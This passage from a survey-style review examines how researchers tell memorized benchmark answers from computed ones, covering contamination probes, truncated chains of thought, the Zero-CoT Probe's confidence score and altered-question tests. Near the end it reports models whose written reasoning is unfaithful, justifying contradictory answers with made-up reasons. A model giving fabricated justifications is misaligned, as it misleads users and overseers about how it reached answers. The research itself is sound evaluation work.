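STIM is less useful for finding out how a model reached a correct answer. If the model writes "12 × 80 = 960", the token 960 may get a high score because 960 often follows "12 × 80 =" in the training data. But a model that had calculated the product would also be likely to write 960. Even if the model recalled the product, 160 could still be a reasoned answer.

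### Exposure that the probes miss

Most of these probes fail when the question has been reworded. If a model trained on a paraphrase of Jack's problem, a search for shared phrases may find nothing, and the model may neither complete the original wording nor assign it an unusually high probability. Translations are even harder to catch by matching words. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that no single method covers every type of contamination. It also advises auditors to record how much time passed between a test's publication and the end of a model's training data, which is useful even when no probe detects contamination.

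Later training can also weaken the signs that a model has seen a question. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen2.5 model on half the questions from six tests, then checked how well ten probes could tell these questions from the other half. The best probe had an average AUROC of 0.89 before reinforcement learning and 0.80 afterwards. The AUROC for average surprisal, another probe, fell from 0.75 to 0.61.

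Most of the benefit of having seen the questions remained after reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues reported a benefit of 7.1 percentage points, but they compared the contaminated model with an uncontaminated one that had not had reinforcement learning. Compared with an uncontaminated model that had also been trained this way, the advantage was 5.0 points.

They also contaminated four models that were already strong at reasoning. Average scores rose by between 2.7 and 11.8 points, yet no probe averaged an AUROC above 0.66 for any of them. The models had also become more confident on similar unseen questions, so the seen ones no longer stood out. If probes find no contamination in a modern reasoning model, that is weak evidence that it has not seen a test.

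### Exposure and use

Even if a developer confirms that Jack's problem was in the training data, the model may still have worked out 160. It may never have stored a link from the question to the answer, or it may have stored one and calculated anyway. In Logan's simulations, calculation sometimes finished before memory retrieval, even after much practice.

A model can also retrieve the answer to a question it has never seen. For example, it can learn from an encyclopedia that Paris is the capital of France, then recall that fact to answer a new quiz question. Even a perfect search of the training data for the quiz question would find nothing, although the answer came from memory.

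In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measured how much exposure changes a model's answers, using 2,048 new programming tasks. Each task had four options, and the correct one depended on an arbitrary pairing that no one could work out from the task. For each of two models and two programming languages, Singh trained two versions, giving each the pairings for a different half of the tasks. Singh could then compare answers to the same task from a version that had seen its pairing and one that had not.

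Without exposure, the models answered correctly about 25% of the time, as expected from guessing. Exposure raised this by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, and by almost as much when Singh reworded the tasks. The stored pairings did not depend on the exact text, which is another reason not to rely on searches for matching words.

Yet exposure usually made no difference. In the most affected case, accuracy rose from 25.0% to 35.7%. If the model picked at random whenever it did not recall the answer, it recalled the answer in only about 14% of trials, although its training had included each pairing 64 times. The exact percentage has little meaning outside this experiment, because Singh ran the models with the effect of the added training reduced to less than half strength. But the result does show that a model can be trained on an answer many times and still mostly fail to use it.

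Any improvement on these tasks had to come from memory, because the models had no other way to find the answer. Jack's problem is different because a model can easily solve it. To find out whether a model remembered the answer or worked it out, researchers have to examine how it answers. For example, the Zero-CoT Probe removes the model's written reasoning, and LogitTrace reads its activations.

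## Can the model still answer when its reasoning is removed?

If a model's written steps produced its answer, removing the steps should often change the answer. Researchers can test this by making the model answer before it has written anything or partway through its chain of thought.

### Cutting the chain of thought short

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, called this test early answering. They had a model with 175 billion weights write 100 chains of thought for each question in eight multiple-choice tests. The chains averaged four sentences. The researchers cut each chain short at every possible point, starting before the first sentence, and asked for an answer each time. They then checked how often these answers matched the one the model gave after the full chain.

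Plotting the share of matching answers against the amount of reasoning kept gives a curve that rises to 100%. Lanham and colleagues summarized each curve by the area above it. An area near 0 means the model almost always gave its final answer from the start, and a larger area means the later sentences often changed it.

| Test | Area above the curve | Accuracy without steps | Accuracy with steps |
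|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 0.26 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 68% | 71% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 96% | 96% |

The written steps changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on ARC Easy and two other sets of science questions. On LogiQA, the steps often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one point, so they must have lost almost as many correct answers as they gained. The gain in accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much a model relies on its steps.

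### What an unchanged answer can and can't show

If the model gives the same answer after steps are removed from its written reasoning, it didn't need those steps to reach the answer. It could have either retrieved the answer or calculated it without writing out the work.

Another experiment by Lanham and colleagues shows that silent computation can easily produce this result. They asked models of several sizes to add 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers, each two or three digits long. Written steps changed the answer less often when the model was larger or the sum was shorter. There are hundreds of thousands of pairs of three-digit numbers, so the models are unlikely to have memorized most of their sums. The larger models were probably better at adding without writing anything down. On seven of the eight multiple-choice tests, written steps also changed the answer less often for the model with 175 billion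 weights than for one with 13 billion.

A model can also copy the answer from the part of the chain that remains. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, adjusted for this when they cut chains of thought on grade-school problems in 11 languages. Their score is

LRS = ∫₀¹ a(r) (1 − g(r)) dr

where r is the fraction of the chain that remains, a(r) is the model's accuracy at that point, and g(r) is the share of its correct answers that already appear in the visible text. With g(r) left out, the score for English was 0.75 for R1-Qwen-32B and 0.88 for Nemotron-32B, two reasoning models built on the same base model. With it, the scores were 0.53 and 0.11. Nemotron often wrote the right answer in the first fifth of its chain and then kept going, so most of its early answers could have been copies.

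Lanham and colleagues acknowledged that they had no independent way to find out how the model really reached its answers. According to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), Parcalabescu and Frank objected that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent rather than how it works inside. Removing the whole chain of reasoning at least ensures that the model isn't copying its answer from it. To tell whether the model remembered the answer or computed it silently, researchers also need to estimate how well it would do without memory.

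### The Zero-CoT Probe

The Zero-CoT Probe, which Lan and colleagues introduced in 2026, gets this estimate from altered questions. In their altered version of Jack's problem, Emily stacks 5 notebooks to a height of 15 inches. An inch holds 90 pages, so each notebook has 15 × 90 / 5 = 270 pages on average. The problem takes the same two operations as Jack's, on numbers of similar size. A model that can silently calculate 160 should be about as likely to get 270, but a stored link between Jack's problem and 160 would not help it do so.

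The researchers first make the model answer without reasoning. With an open-weight model, they begin its reply with "The final answer is" and an opening bracket, so that it has to continue with the answer. With a closed model, they can only instruct it to give just the answer. They then compare its scores on the original and altered questions. A clearly higher score on the originals suggests that the model is recalling stored answers.

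Lan and colleagues had one OpenAI model write the altered questions and their solutions, and kept a question only if two other models judged its answer correct. They also reworded questions while keeping the original numbers. In one of these, Maria has a pile of six "tomes", and the answer is still 160.

Mathematics suits the probe because models usually need their written steps there. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* found that writing out steps produced large gains on both of its mathematics tests for all three models. A correct answer without those steps is therefore more surprising in mathematics than on a test like ARC Easy.

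### Results on questions the models had seen

Lan and colleagues began with two small mathematics models, DeepSeek-Math and Qwen-Math. The developers of both models had confirmed training them on the practice questions from GSM8K and MATH.

For comparison, they needed questions that the models had not seen, so they used GSM1K. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) built this set to match GSM8K, as they describe in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Human annotators wrote the 1,205 problems without help from any language model. Zhang and colleagues matched the number of steps and the size of the answers, and initially kept the set private. When other annotators had to pick the one GSM1K problem out of five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

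The table gives the percentage of correct immediate answers.

| Model and questions | Original | Reworded, same numbers | Altered numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math, MATH | 37.1 | 30.0 | 20.7 |
| Qwen-Math, MATH | 53.1 | 47.1 | 35.3 |
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM8K | 29.8 | 27.6 | 22.2 |
| Qwen-Math, GSM8K | 45.8 | 42.0 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM1K | 16.0 | – | 21.5 |
| Qwen-Math, GSM1K | 23.5 | – | 22.0 |

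Both models did much better on the questions they had seen than on the altered ones. On GSM1K, neither model's accuracy dropped significantly, and DeepSeek-Math did better on the altered questions. Altering a question therefore doesn't seem to make it harder to answer immediately. Lan and colleagues report a GSM1K sample of 500, but 21.5% of 500 is not a whole number. The real sample was probably smaller, which would make a small drop easier to miss.

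The reworded questions help show what the models had stored. DeepSeek-Math lost 7.1 points on MATH when only the wording changed, and another 9.3 when the numbers changed as well. Part of its advantage on the original questions depended on their exact wording, but more than half remained after the rewording.

Memory need not explain most of the immediate correct answers, even on questions the models had certainly seen. Qwen-Math got 35.3% of the altered MATH questions right, about two-thirds of its score on the originals. If the altered questions are a fair guide, it could have answered about that share of the originals without having memorized the answers, and an auditor who counted every immediate correct answer as recalled would overestimate recall roughly threefold.

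In a second experiment, Lan and colleagues controlled the exposure by training Qwen-Math on six reworded versions of each question in one half of Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. They kept the other half out of this training. Without reasoning, the model then correctly answered 26.1% of the original questions in the trained half, compared with 17.5% of their altered versions. For the other half, the figures were 13.8% and 12.3%. A similar experiment with Qwen3-8B, on questions about subjects such as physics and finance, gave much the same pattern. These experiments are the best evidence for the probe, because this training never included the exact wording of the test questions and the large gap appeared only in the trained half.

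### Turning the gap into a confidence score

Chance can produce a gap between two sets of scores, so Lan and colleagues calculate a p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if the model had no advantage on the original questions. For answers scored as right or wrong, they use McNemar's test, which ignores every pair of questions where the model got both right or both wrong. If memory didn't help, the remaining pairs should split about evenly between those where the model got only the original question right and those where it got only the altered one right.

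They then use a Bayes factor (BF) to convert the p-value into a score called Contamination Confidence. The BF compares how probable the result is if the model is contaminated with how probable it is if the model is clean.

For a clean model, p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their probability density is 1 everywhere. For a contaminated model they cluster near 0. A standard way to describe the cluster is the density ξp^(ξ−1), where ξ is between 0 and 1 and a smaller ξ means that the values cluster more tightly. Dividing by the clean model's density of 1 leaves the expression unchanged, so it is also the Bayes factor:

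BF = ξp^(ξ−1)

Nobody knows the right ξ, so the method takes the one most favourable to contamination. As *From p-Values to Posterior Probabilities of Hypothesis* (2022) notes, the density is highest at ξ = −1/ln p. Since p^(−1/ln p) equals 1/e, substituting this value gives

BF = 1 / (−e p ln p), for p up to 1/e (about 0.37)

For larger p-values, the method sets BF to 1, meaning that the result favours neither side. If contamination was as likely as not before the test, the probability of contamination afterwards is

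C = BF / (BF + 1)

Suppose the test gives p = 0.01. The natural logarithm of 0.01 is −4.605, so BF = 1 / (2.718 × 0.01 × 4.605) = 7.99, and C = 7.99 / 8.99, or about 0.89. DeepSeek-Math's 16-point gap on MATH gave a C of 1.000, and both models' accuracy on GSM1K gave 0.500.

### Why 0.89 is not an 89% chance

The formula gives the strongest evidence a p-value could provide under its assumptions, and the real evidence may be much weaker. Lan and colleagues took the method from Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues (2015), who warn in *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* that the bound can be far too high when a test has little chance of detecting an effect. In their extreme example, p = 0.01 corresponds to a true Bayes factor of only 1.29, which would make C about 0.56 instead of 0.89. They add that the bound need not strictly hold for one-sided tests like this one, although it is usually close.

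The assumed shape of the cluster matters too. *Empirical Bayes factors for common hypothesis tests* (2023) compares three methods at p = 0.05. The method used here gives a Bayes factor of at most 2.45, another gives 2.05, and a third, which assumes a different shape, allows up to 7.55. The corresponding values of C are 0.71, 0.67 and 0.88.

Lan and colleagues also chose a prior probability of contamination of 50%. They did so to avoid a subjective judgment, but the choice is still a judgment, and 50% is high for a test that the developer had no chance to see. If an auditor started with a 10% probability instead, a Bayes factor of 7.99 would raise it to 47%.

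C is never below 0.5 because BF is never below 1. DeepSeek-Math scored 0.5 even though it did better on the altered GSM1K questions, which is evidence against contamination. A score of 0.5 means that the probe found no evidence of stored answers, not that the model has an even chance of being contaminated.

Lan and colleagues also present C as a measure of how severe the contamination is, but it depends heavily on the number of questions. When they tested their contaminated Qwen-Math on 50 questions, a gap of 10 points gave C = 0.58. With 1,000 questions, a nearly identical gap gave 1.00. The gap is a better measure of severity, and C only indicates how confident an auditor can be that a gap exists.

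The probe can detect smaller effects by measuring the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, even when the model writes a different one. With the same 50 questions, the probability of the answer's first token already gave C = 0.95. This measurement requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies often don't provide.

### Audits of widely used models

Lan and colleagues also applied the probe to the official test questions of GSM8K and to MATH-500, though they did not know which of these questions the models had seen. Qwen-Math scored 34.0% on the original MATH-500 questions and 32.4% on the altered ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. Yet in the study by Wu and colleagues, a version of the same model had completed more than half of these problems word for word. The model may have memorized the text of many problems without linking each one to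 its answer strongly enough to produce it immediately. The first token of the original answers did have a higher average probability (0.36) than that of the altered answers (0.27).

GPT-4o scored 38.0% on the original MATH-500 questions and 32.9% on the altered ones, which gives a C of 0.98. On GSM8K the gap was 2.7 points and C was 0.86. Lan and colleagues call the contamination definitive on both tests, but that is too strong for GSM8K because the formula gives a high C even when the gap is small. For the newer GPT-5.1, C was about 0.55 on both tests. Lan and colleagues suggest that OpenAI filtered test questions out of its training data, but the probe can't identify the cause.

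With closed models like these, nobody outside the company can be sure that the model answered immediately, because it may follow the instruction to print only a number and still reason out of sight first. Lan and colleagues expect their instruction to become less effective as companies optimize models for step-by-step reasoning. The instruction seems to have mostly worked on GPT-5.1, which got only 55% of the original GSM8K questions right, while even the much weaker Qwen-Math gets about 96% of such questions right when it writes out its steps.

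Even if a model follows the instruction to answer without written steps, the probe becomes less useful as models get better at solving problems that way. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of GSM1K without written steps, so it would probably do almost as well on altered grade-school questions as on ones it had memorized. The probe can detect memorization only on questions that the model would often get wrong without it, and for the newest models those questions have to be much harder than grade-school ones.

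### Changing one number

Liu and colleagues tried to separate memory from silent computation with a smaller change. They tested three reasoning models on 250 GSM8K problems and their translations into ten other languages. In English, French and Chinese, the largest model answered about a fifth of the problems correctly on the first attempt without any reasoning steps. The researchers then took the problems that a model had solved without steps at least once in ten attempts, and raised one number in each slightly, usually by 1 or 2. For instance, changing the number of pages in an inch of Jack's books from 80 to 82 made the answer 164.

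A model that had only memorized the answer should still give 160. In English, the three models gave the old answer to 27% to 32% of the edited problems when they answered without steps, and to 16% to 25% when they could reason first. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models have memorized some answers but mostly recalculate.

The first part of this conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the true share of remembered answers is probably well below 30%. About 10% of the edited problems still had the old answer, so returning it was correct. Each model also had ten attempts, and a single match seems to have counted. The edits were so small that a rough silent calculation could also give 160 when the right answer was 164.

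But the study doesn't show that the models recalculated the rest, because it doesn't report how often they gave the new correct answer. An answer of 150, for example, would match neither the old answer nor the new one. Lan and colleagues' design is better in this respect because it scores the model on the correct answer to the altered question.

Liu and colleagues also reworded the problems without changing the numbers. The models still solved 70% to 86% of the reworded English problems without writing out steps, which the researchers count as evidence of reasoning. But stored links can survive rewording, as they did in DeepSeek-Math and Qwen-Math, so only changing the numbers distinguishes memory from calculation.

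The drop in scores on harder problems is better evidence for silent computation, which should fail more often on longer problems. After the adjustment for copying, the smallest model's score for early correct answers in English was 0.38 on the grade-school problems and 0.03 on competition problems from AIME. But the gap may instead exist because the models saw fewer of the AIME problems in training.

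### From a whole test to a single answer

None of these results can settle how a model answered a particular question. Suppose it immediately gives 160 for Jack's books but gets Emily's notebooks wrong. It may have remembered 160, or it may be able to do such sums silently about half the time and have been lucky with this one. The GSM1K results show that luck matters. DeepSeek-Math got more of the altered questions right than the originals, so in at least some pairs it solved only the altered question, which memory of the original can't explain.

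Testing the model on many altered versions of the same problem would be a better test. If it answered 160 to the original problem every time but solved almost none of 50 similar problems about stacks of books, a stored link between that problem and its answer would explain the 160 much better than luck.

Even this would only show that the model can retrieve 160 when it has to answer immediately. It might still work the answer out when it can write its steps. When Lan and colleagues let Qwen-Math do so, it solved 95.8% of the original GSM8K questions and 96.2% of the altered ones. They interpret this as reasoning hiding the model's memorization. But stored answers can't explain the score on the altered questions, so the model can clearly solve such problems when it writes its steps. It may have solved the originals the same way, without using its stored answers.

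## Does the answer follow when the question is changed?

Lan and colleagues altered questions that a model had to answer without writing out any steps. Other researchers let the model reason as usual, and some of their changes did much more than replace the numbers.

### Four possible outcomes

Suppose a model has answered 160 to the problem about Jack's books. A researcher can reword the problem or change its content. For example, if an inch holds 90 pages instead of 80, the correct answer becomes 12 × 90 / 6 = 180. After either change, the model may repeat 160 or give another answer.

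| Change to the question | The model repeats its answer | The model gives a different answer |
|---|---|---|
| New wording, same meaning | Expected from reasoning, but also from a stored link that survives rewording | The answer depended on the wording, or varies by chance |
| New meaning, new correct answer | The model may have retrieved the old answer or overlooked the change | Expected from reasoning, if the new answer is correct |

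A change of meaning is the better test for memory, because reasoning and retrieval then predict different answers.

*DS-1000* (2022), a set of data science programming problems, is an early test with both kinds of change. The accuracy of Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, fell by 3.4% when the problem changed but the solution stayed the same, and by 9.0% when the solution changed too. One would expect the larger drop if Codex had stored some of the solutions, but changing the solutions may also have made the problems harder.

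To avoid this ambiguity, a variant should be about as hard as the original. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) requires an altered logic puzzle to look much like the original, be solvable by the same kind of reasoning, and be roughly as difficult, but have a different solution. Some of the best-known tests do not meet these conditions.

### New numbers in familiar problems

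In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with slots for names and numbers, and generated 50 variants from each. They tested 25 models, which wrote out their steps, and found them consistently less accurate on the variants than on the originals. They concluded that the models had limited ability to reason.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test with 20 of these models. They objected that 50 variants of one problem are not 50 independent problems, since a model that struggles with one variant will probably struggle with the rest. For each model, they therefore fitted an equation that gives every template its own level of difficulty:

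log-odds of a correct answer = bᵢ + βV

Here bᵢ is the baseline for template i, V is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a variant, and β is the effect of being a variant. This effect was statistically significant for only 8 of the 20 models. For 5 of those 8, it was not significant under any of four other prompt formats.

The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had claimed otherwise. Długosz and colleagues measured the size of the numbers by adding the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each problem. Jack's problem contains 6, 12 and 80, which gives 0.78 + 1.08 + 1.90 = 3.76, and changing the 80 to 800 would raise the total by 1. When they added this measure to the equation, half of the significant effects disappeared. The models whose effects disappeared may have done worse on the variants only because the arithmetic was harder.

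The reanalysis removes the main support for the general claim that language models fail when the numbers change, but it doesn't show that the other 12 models had no stored answers. With only 100 original problems, a real drop of a few points is hard to distinguish from chance, and a model could have memorized a handful of the problems without visibly changing its average.

### Details that should not matter

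Mirzadeh and colleagues reported much larger drops, of up to 65%, when they added an irrelevant remark to each problem. The correct answer stays the same, so a model that reasons well should ignore the remark. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated this test in March 2026 with the same version of GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its remarks, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones for 945 problems. The models' scores fell about as much as in the original study, but GPT-5.5 classified only 117 of the new remarks as irrelevant. One of these was that some of the boys in a problem are siblings of some of the girls. One of the rejected remarks was that the goods had been on sale for €12 each the previous month, which leaves the reader with two prices to choose from.

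On the 117 problems with truly irrelevant remarks, the three models lost at most 2 points, which could easily be chance. A sample this small might hide a modest drop, but not one of 30 points. GPT-4o was the same model as before, so progress in AI can't explain its recovery. The better explanation is that the models had been using information that a reasonable reader might also have used. Apple's own remarks may have been different, but nobody outside the company can check them, so the 65% figure is poor evidence about memory or reasoning.

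Changes of style also have fairly small effects on medical questions. Cai, Wang and colleagues, in *Understanding the limitations of medical reasoning in large language models*, added irrelevant medical details to exam questions or rewrote them using clinicians' style and abbreviations. The accuracy of nine models fell by up to 9.4%.

### Problems that need a different method

A model can memorize a method as well as an answer, and a memorized method still works when only the numbers in a problem change. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) therefore wrote two variants of each of 279 difficult problems from MATH. Both variants had new answers and were equally similar in appearance to the original problem, but the original method solved only the first.

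| Model | Original | Same method works | New method needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

The best evidence of stored answers comes from the easier variants, where Huang and colleagues separated problems in MATH's practice set, which developers often train on, from those in its test set. MetaMath-13B, a mathematics model, solved 32.3% of the original practice problems but only 7.3% of their easier variants. On the test problems, it did slightly better on the variants (7.8%) than on the originals (5.2%). If the variants were just harder, its score should have dropped on both sets. Llama 3.1 8B scored 10 points lower on the variants than on the originals for the practice problems, but 2 points higher for the test problems. o1-mini's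 score dropped by less than a point on the practice problems, so there is no sign that it depended on stored answers.

The drop on the harder variants is more difficult to interpret because Huang and colleagues designed them to require more advanced mathematics. Some of the 16 points that o1-mini lost must therefore reflect difficulty. To see how much was due to memory, they read 20 wrong answers and attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorization. With a sample of 20, the true share for o1-mini could be from about 20% to 64%.

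One of these errors occurred on a problem about ten people at a round table, three of whom are chosen at random. The probability that the three sit next to each other is 1/12. In the variant, the three give presentations in a fixed order, and the second presenter has to sit next to both the first and the third. There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ways to choose three presenters in order. The second can be any of the ten people, and the two neighbours can go in either order, so 20 of the 720 ways qualify and the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right in half of 20 attempts. In some of the other attempts, it treated the new condition as the old one, repeated the original reasoning and answered 1/12.

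### Famous puzzles made easy

If a variant is easier than the original, difficulty can't explain why a model fails on it. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) made small edits to 97 well-known puzzles so that the answers were obvious.

One puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons on an island. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? Each meeting changes the difference between the numbers of any two colours by 0 or 3. For all the chameleons to end up one colour, the numbers of the other two colours must both reach zero, so their difference must start as a multiple of 3. The differences here are 2, 2 and 4, so the answer is no. In the easy version there are 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Each purple one can meet a yellow one, and then all of them are maroon.

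All ten models that Malek and colleagues tested on the full set did worse on the easy versions. GPT-4o's score fell from 75.3% to 19.6%, and that of o3, a newer OpenAI model, fell from 87.6% to 74.2%. The researchers then moved 64 of the easy puzzles to new settings, keeping the logic the same but changing the text so that it no longer resembled the famous puzzles. The chameleons, for instance, became football fans who switch teams.

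| Model | Famous puzzle | Easy version | Easy version in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

The new settings make this study convincing. Every model scored 5 to 19 points higher when the easy puzzle no longer looked like the famous one, so the resemblance itself was causing errors. It does not explain every error, though, because o1 regained only 9 of the 27 points it had lost. Some of the "easy" versions may be less obvious than the researchers intended, or a model may still recognize the puzzle in its new setting.

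The models' written solutions are more direct evidence than their scores. Of o1's 97 solutions to the easy puzzles, 38 contained material that belonged to the original puzzle, and 22 reproduced the original solution almost exactly and were wrong. On the easy chameleon puzzle, o1 correctly answered yes, but it used the argument about multiples of 3, which shows only that the original objection no longer applies. It never mentioned that the purple and yellow chameleons could pair off.

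These models and puzzles are from 2025 or earlier, and the newest model in the table did no worse on the easy versions than on the originals. So the results are better evidence about how to detect recall than about how often current models rely on it.

Models sometimes mistake a new problem for an old one even when the question isn't designed to trick them. In *League of LLMs*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2025) had eight models write original mathematics questions for one another. In 22 of 280 answers (7.9%), the model treated the question as a classic one of similar form. DeepSeek-R1, for example, tried to rewrite a series as an infinite product, which works for a famous series in number theory but not for the one in the question.

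### Has the model recalled the answer or corrected the question?

A sensible reader who finds an odd detail in a familiar question may assume it is a typo and answer the usual question. *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models do this, using 158 simple problems in Chinese, each paired with a version that differs by a word or phrase. In one original, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, so they meet after about 2.3 hours. In the altered version, they drive away from each other and never meet.

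DeepSeek-R1 scored 86% on the original problems and 23% on the altered versions, and o1 scored 86% and 30%. Yan and colleagues then told the models that the problems were correct and should be taken literally. This raised DeepSeek-R1's score on the altered versions to 26% and o1's to 41%. Across all the models, the average drop shrank only from 52 to 47 points, so Yan and colleagues concluded that the models' mistaking the changes for typing errors was not the main cause.

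But the instruction was a flawed test of this. Of the 158 altered problems, 32 have no solution. Telling a model that such a problem is correct may encourage it to look for an answer, and asking how many hours the cars need to meet implies that they will meet. The instruction also made some models too literal. Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems fell from 82% to 44%, and models sometimes refused to say whether a game was fair without a definition of fairness.

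In at least one case, a model noticed the change but rejected it. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes an altered version of the Fibonacci puzzle, which is about how many rabbits a breeding pair will produce. In this version, the rabbits are permanently infertile, so their number never changes. A reasoning model considered this reading, dismissed it as trivial, decided that the infertility must be temporary, and gave the usual growth pattern. Its expectations about the puzzle clearly came from training, but its written steps suggest that it reinterpreted the question rather than simply recalling an answer.

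A model that answers 2.3 hours for cars driving apart may have calculated that answer rather than retrieved it. It could have misread "opposite directions" as "towards each other" and divided 300 by 130. Researchers could tell which happened by changing the numbers as well as the condition. If the cars start 390 km apart and the model answers 3 hours, it is still using the old method rather than repeating the old answer.

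An error on the variant also does not prove that the model recalled its answer to the original. A model may be able to solve the original from scratch but get the variant wrong because it looks familiar and the model tries to recall the answer, much as people tried to retrieve 24 # 16 after practising 24 × 16. If the model repeats the original answer, it has some stored association with the problem. This makes recall of the original more likely, since the association should be at least as strong when the text matches exactly, but the model may be able to reach that answer by both recall and reasoning. An error that matches nothing in the original is not evidence of an association.

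### Removing the correct option

Researchers can change a multiple-choice question by altering only its answer options. Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then became correct. They argued that because this answer has no connection with the subject, a model can't find it by association and has to reject each of the other options.

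They tested models on 13,346 MMLU questions and 950 unpublished questions from Spanish university entrance exams. They did not ask the models to write out their steps. On MMLU in English, o3-mini fell from 89% to 65%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 40%, and GPT-3.5 from 66% to 9%. Across all the tests, models lost between 10% and 93% of their original score.

Earlier exposure to the questions can explain only a small part of the losses that Sánchez Salido and colleagues took as a sign of memorization. In their comparison, the average loss was 57% on MMLU and 50% on the unpublished exams, whose questions the models could not have memorized.

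The test also doesn't separate recall from reasoning. If Jack's problem offered 80, 120, 200 and "None of the other answers", a model would choose the last option whether it had calculated 160 or remembered it, because 160 isn't listed. The models that fail are those that neither recall the answer nor work it out, and instead pick the option that seems to fit the question best. This weakness is worth detecting, but it has more to do with what Nwadike and colleagues call comprehension than with stored answers.

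Some models also seem to avoid the new option. Sánchez Salido and colleagues point out that "None of the others" appears in many exams but is seldom correct. GPT-3.5's score of 9% is far below the 25% it would get by guessing among four options, so ignorance alone can't explain it.

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made the same replacement in 100 medical exam questions and asked six models to reason step by step. A clinician checked the new questions, and the researchers kept the 68 for which "None of the other answers" was now correct. Accuracy fell from 93% to 84% for DeepSeek-R1, from 96% to 79% for o3-mini, and from 81% to 43% for Llama 3.3 70B. For the other three models, it fell by 26 to 37 percentage points.

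The models wrote out their reasoning here, so the drops are harder to blame on a hasty choice. But only 68 of the 100 questions passed the check, which reveals a problem with the method. Medical questions often ask for the best next step, and when the best option is removed, the second best may become a reasonable answer. Sánchez Salido and colleagues used a program to exclude questions with incompatible options, such as "All of the above", but it would not catch questions like these.

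*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, November 2026) tested fourteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on medical exam questions, with all the answer options and with none. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% with the options to 50.9% without them. Options help a model that reasons as well as one that remembers, because they rule out other answers and show how specific the answer should be.

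Nananukul and Kejriwal also gave the models only the options and asked them to reconstruct the question. The strongest models reconstructed about one question in four, yet the models' accuracy held up on the questions they could not reconstruct. A model may fail to reconstruct a question it has seen, or use distinctive options to guess one it hasn't. Still, if the high scores came mostly from remembered questions, accuracy should have been clearly lower on the questions the models could not reconstruct.

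### Asking a question both ways round

Swapping the two things in a comparison reverses the correct answer without making the question any harder. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) used 4,834 pairs of such questions in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. For example, they asked whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro, and separately whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River. The river is in India and Salar de Arizaro is a salt flat in Argentina, so the answers are no and yes.

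Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts, and in one of them it correctly explained that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. But it answered no to the second question in 126 of 200 attempts. Here it argued that places on different continents are not south of one another in any meaningful sense. In other pairs, a model gave the same film two different release dates, each supporting the answer it gave.

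Arcuschin and colleagues collected ten answers to each question and counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to all the questions of that type leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 points.
- The question it did worse on was the one whose correct answer went against this lean.

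By this measure, 13.49% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 7.42% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest rate, 0.04% (only two pairs), when it could reason at length before answering. When the researchers collected more answers from the eight models with the lowest rates, about a quarter of those models' unfaithful pairs no longer met the conditions, so some of these small figures are due to chance.

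More reasoning did not always help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate rose slightly with a much larger reasoning allowance. On some questions where it had previously responded that it lacked the information, it generated a longer chain of thought with made-up reasons for an answer.

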